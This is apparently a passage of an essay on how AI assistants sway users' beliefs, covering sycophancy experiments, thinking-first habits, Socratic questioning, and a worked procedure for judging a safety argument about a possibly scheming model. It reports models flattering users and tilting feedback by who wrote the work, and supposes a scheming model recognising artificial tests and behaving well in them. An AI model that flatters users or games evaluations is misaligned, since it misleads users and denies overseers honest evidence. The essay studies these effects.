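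Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the score for some of the six models and raised it for others. A more detailed method worked better. The models first considered what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, then what they would answer if they ignored the user's assumption. This brought most scores close to zero, but Claude Haiku, which already tended to go against the user's suggestion, did so even more.

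Both studies measured only models' answers, not whether better answers change what users believe. Naveed and Fain's results are a reason for caution about assuming that they do. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged answers to factual questions, their accuracy-first assistant ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But the two versions changed people's opinions at about the same rate.

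### Forming a view before the assistant helps

Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his. Two experiments have tested versions of this habit, but neither measured attitudes.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept*, asked people in China to write about banning private cars from city centres or moving to a four-day week. One group could not use the AI until they had submitted a position and an outline. They then had to compare the AI's points with their own, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words. A second group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI.

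The analysis covered 659 of the 900 people who started. On a seven-point scale for quality of reasoning, those who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on the later essay than those who had never had AI (d = −0.28). Those who had started with their own outline scored 0.21 points higher than the group without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. So they reasoned no worse than that group, at least for a quarter of an hour. It is unclear how much of this came from writing the outline first, because they also had to compare, disagree and rewrite.

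Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

With 30 minutes to work, people who got the chatbot for the last ten made about as many valid arguments as people without one (5.3 and 5.1), but their essays were less biased towards their own side (3.4 compared with 4.4). With only ten minutes, late access produced the worst essays, which scored 1.9 on average, about half the score of people who had the chatbot from the start. Thinking first therefore seems to require enough time, which people who turn to an assistant because they are in a hurry may not have.

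A more balanced essay doesn't mean the writer's opinion is more independent, since a chatbot used late in the writing may have supplied the other side's arguments and changed some minds with them. Committing to an answer first doesn't prevent influence either. People in the experiment with happy and sad faces gave their own answers first, and participants in the 2026 co-writing study had stated their opinions weeks in advance, but the AI still influenced both groups. A view written down in advance is most useful as a record to compare with later views.

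### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant that asks questions leaves the user to find the answers, so it should be less likely to impose its own. *It Matters How You Say It (2026)* compared several styles of help for people evaluating information. Participants changed their initial answer 79.8% of the time when the assistant simply gave an answer, and 62.8% of the time when it asked Socratic questions.

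This is a measured change in what people concluded, but not clearly an improvement. Of the people who changed their answers after Socratic questions, only 6.7% reached the correct one, compared with 55.8% of those who changed after a direct answer. The questions prompted doubt without helping people resolve it. A researcher who wants to stay independent and also be right may need both questions and some information that helps her answer them.

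In *It makes you think (2025)*, an assistant accompanied its suggestions with "provocations", short texts intended to make users think critically about the suggestions. Users agreed that the provocations helped them think critically and influenced their decisions. But the co-writing experiments give good reason to doubt users' own reports about their thinking.

### Reasonable advice that nobody has tested on users

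People who worry about flattery often recommend presenting an idea as a stranger's. Naveed and Fain's tests of feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work suggest that this could help. When users said they had written the work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When they said they had not written it, the feedback became more positive in 45.6%, close to the 50% expected if the statement made no difference.

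Some people go further and present the idea as one they are sceptical of. That probably replaces a bias towards praise with a bias towards criticism. When the user claimed to dislike the work, feedback became more positive in only 2.2% of comparisons. A harsh review prompted this way is no better evidence about the idea than a flattering one.

The source to which a user attributes an answer also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, each accompanied by a right or wrong suggestion. Attributing a wrong answer to an expert reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points, and attributing it to ChatGPT reduced accuracy by less. Writing "we think" and asking what "we" think the answer is reduced accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. A user who wants an independent assessment should therefore avoid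 attributing an answer to an impressive source or writing "we", which comes naturally after a long collaboration.

Consulting models from different developers could expose a bias that only one model has, such as a preference for its developer's own safety methods. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same errors, as Spiro found in forecasting. Disagreement is more useful, because it means at least one model is wrong and gives the researcher something specific to investigate.

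She can also open a fresh session, with memory turned off, and ask for the best case against her view, because the earlier conversation might make the model more likely to agree with her. But a capable model can write a persuasive case against almost anything, so the case should lower her confidence only if it contains a fact she didn't know or points out a flaw in her reasoning that she can confirm. Asking for the best case on each side, in separate sessions, makes it easier to see how much of the persuasiveness is just good writing.

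### A procedure for judging a safety argument

A writer can combine several of these measures. Suppose a colleague argues that the company's next model is unlikely to be scheming because it told no lies in 2,000 test conversations. Nadia reads the argument and, before she opens an assistant, writes down a 30% probability that the model is scheming. She gives the test results almost no weight because she thinks a scheming model would recognise artificial tests and behave well in them. She adds that realistic tests would change her mind.

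Nadia then starts a new session and asks what the results imply about scheming, without saying what her estimate is or who wrote the argument. The assistant points out that 200 of the conversations were copies of real ones, with nothing to mark them as tests. It also writes several paragraphs about how thorough the evaluation was. She now writes down 10%.

The next morning, without looking at the assistant's text, she writes down what new reason justified the change. She remembers the 200 realistic conversations and confirms that they are in the test records. She estimates that a scheming model would have had a 50% chance of getting through them without lying, while a model that wasn't scheming would almost certainly have done so. Her original odds that the model was scheming were 3 to 7. The new evidence halves them to 1.5 to 7, or a probability of about 18%.

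The reason explains the fall from 30% to 18%, but not the further fall to 10%. Nadia looks for another reason, and the only one she finds is that the evaluation sounded thorough. So she uses 18% and asks a colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's answer to check the 50% estimate.

Writing down reasons also carries a risk, because explaining an answer made the shift in attitude larger in the Swedish choice-blindness experiments. If Nadia starts from 10% and looks for a justification, she may invent one and become more attached to the number. She should check each reason against the records before deciding how much it should change her estimate, and return to her first estimate if no reason holds up. The procedure can't detect a selection of facts that is true but one-sided, so she should also ask for the case on both sides. Nobody has tested whether the procedure makes researchers' judgements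 more accurate.

### Why one researcher's experience is weak evidence

Nadia might not notice an assistant's influence on her. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control and still missed it. She can't rely on her memory either, since people in the 2023 experiment remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's side than they had been. Her written estimates solve the memory problem, but they don't show what she would have concluded without the assistant. Another hour of thinking alone might also have taken her from 30% to 20%.

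To find out, she could flip a coin for each new question to decide whether to work on it with a model. She would record her probability before and after working on each question. A colleague would get the model's own estimate for every question and hide it from her until she had finished. She could then compare how far she moved towards the model's estimate when she consulted it and when she didn't. The questions without a model show how much she would have moved that way anyway, for example because the model was right.

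The number of questions she needs in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average movements, divided by the standard deviation of those movements. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If d is 0.5, she needs about 63 questions per group, which would take about seven months at four questions a week. If d is 0.2, close to the shift in the 2023 experiment, she needs about 392 per group, which would take almost four years, and her employer would replace the model many times in that period.

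Researchers could pool their records. Twenty people with 40 questions each would have 800 in total, which would give them about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 if the model affected everyone equally. The effect probably varies between researchers, and if its standard deviation were 0.2, the chance would fall to about two thirds. Having forty researchers with 20 questions each would raise it to about 73%, because the result would depend less on who happened to take part.

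The questions should also vary. If all forty researchers assess the same safety argument with the same model, the model's answer could dominate the result. The researchers would also have to record every question they start, since they may skip the paperwork when they are rushed and relying on the model most. Companies could keep the safety arguments confidential, because the analysis needs only the probabilities, the model's estimate and the result of the coin flip.

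Pooling would show whether models change researchers' beliefs, but a change towards a model's answers can be an improvement. To learn whether it is, the researchers would have to include questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a safety method will still work in an experiment nobody has run yet. Results on those questions might not apply to questions that no experiment can settle.

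### What developers ask of their models

All of these methods require extra work from the user. Developers can also try to train models to leave people's judgement intact, and the two best-known statements of how models should behave both address this.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to protect users' "epistemic autonomy". Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic reasons, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. OpenAI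 also tells it not to be sycophantic, and to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise.

OpenAI's rule against having an agenda is poorly suited to latent persuasion. A model can mention one side's arguments more often without having an agenda, because those arguments appeared more often in its training data. Anthropic's request for balance covers that case better, but it doesn't define what counts as balanced. Giving equal space to both sides would be misleading if nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

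Both companies also want their models to be useful critics, and a useful critic changes people's minds. If Nadia asks for the most serious flaw in her argument, a good answer emphasises one point and omits many others. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs (2025)*, people changed their beliefs most after detailed answers in a moderately confident tone. A researcher would want both qualities in a critic. An assistant could avoid influencing her by being vague, but Anthropic's constitution treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

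The conflict is smaller when the user knows what kind of help she is getting. Nadia asked the assistant to find a flaw, so she can treat the answer as one side of the case. If she had asked only for a grammar check and the assistant had softened her conclusion, she would have had no reason to check whether its edits had changed her position. A developer could allow the assistant to criticize strongly on request but require it, when editing, to preserve the writer's claims and point out any it changes.

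A developer could start checking compliance by testing the model's output. One test would be to submit the same safety argument on behalf of users who support it and users who oppose it, then use a measure like Bhalla and Gligorić's to compare the feedback. The developer could also repeat Tsirtsis and colleagues' test of whether a model's edits shift texts towards one side.

Such tests can't show whether people keep their independent judgement, so the developer would also need experiments with users. A good experiment would use questions with known answers, some of which the model gets wrong. Suppose one assistant moves users 20 points towards its answer whether it is right or wrong, and another moves them 20 points when it is right but only 5 when it is wrong. Both have the same influence when they are right, but the second assistant's users are apparently able to weigh its reasons. The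 target shouldn't be zero influence, because an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would pass a test for steering but be useless as a critic.

Developers have a commercial reason not to make a model too independent. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated the version that put accuracy first about half a point lower for trust than the ordinary one, on a five-point scale. Its tone may have been the problem, since the instructions changed that as well as how readily it disagreed. If so, developers may be able to make a model more independent without making it less popular.

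### Rules for posts on forums

In March 2025, the moderators of LessWrong, one of the main forums where people discuss alignment, announced a policy against submitting AI text with little or no editing. They asked people who wrote with AI to spend, as a rough guide, at least one minute on every 50 words, and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand.

This protects readers from careless text more than it protects writers from influence. A writer could spend the 20 minutes polishing a model's argument, confirm that each claim is true, and come away more convinced by a one-sided case. The requirement to understand the text helps somewhat, because a person who understands an argument is better able to find its flaws.

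Requiring labels on AI text would help readers judge how much work the author had done. It might do little to limit the text's influence, since labelled AI messages have been about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. For posts about whether an AI system is safe, a forum could ask authors for the probability they gave before consulting a model, the one they give now, and the reason for the difference, which would be more informative than a label. Readers could then examine that reason, and the posts would supply some of the records that researchers need to pool.
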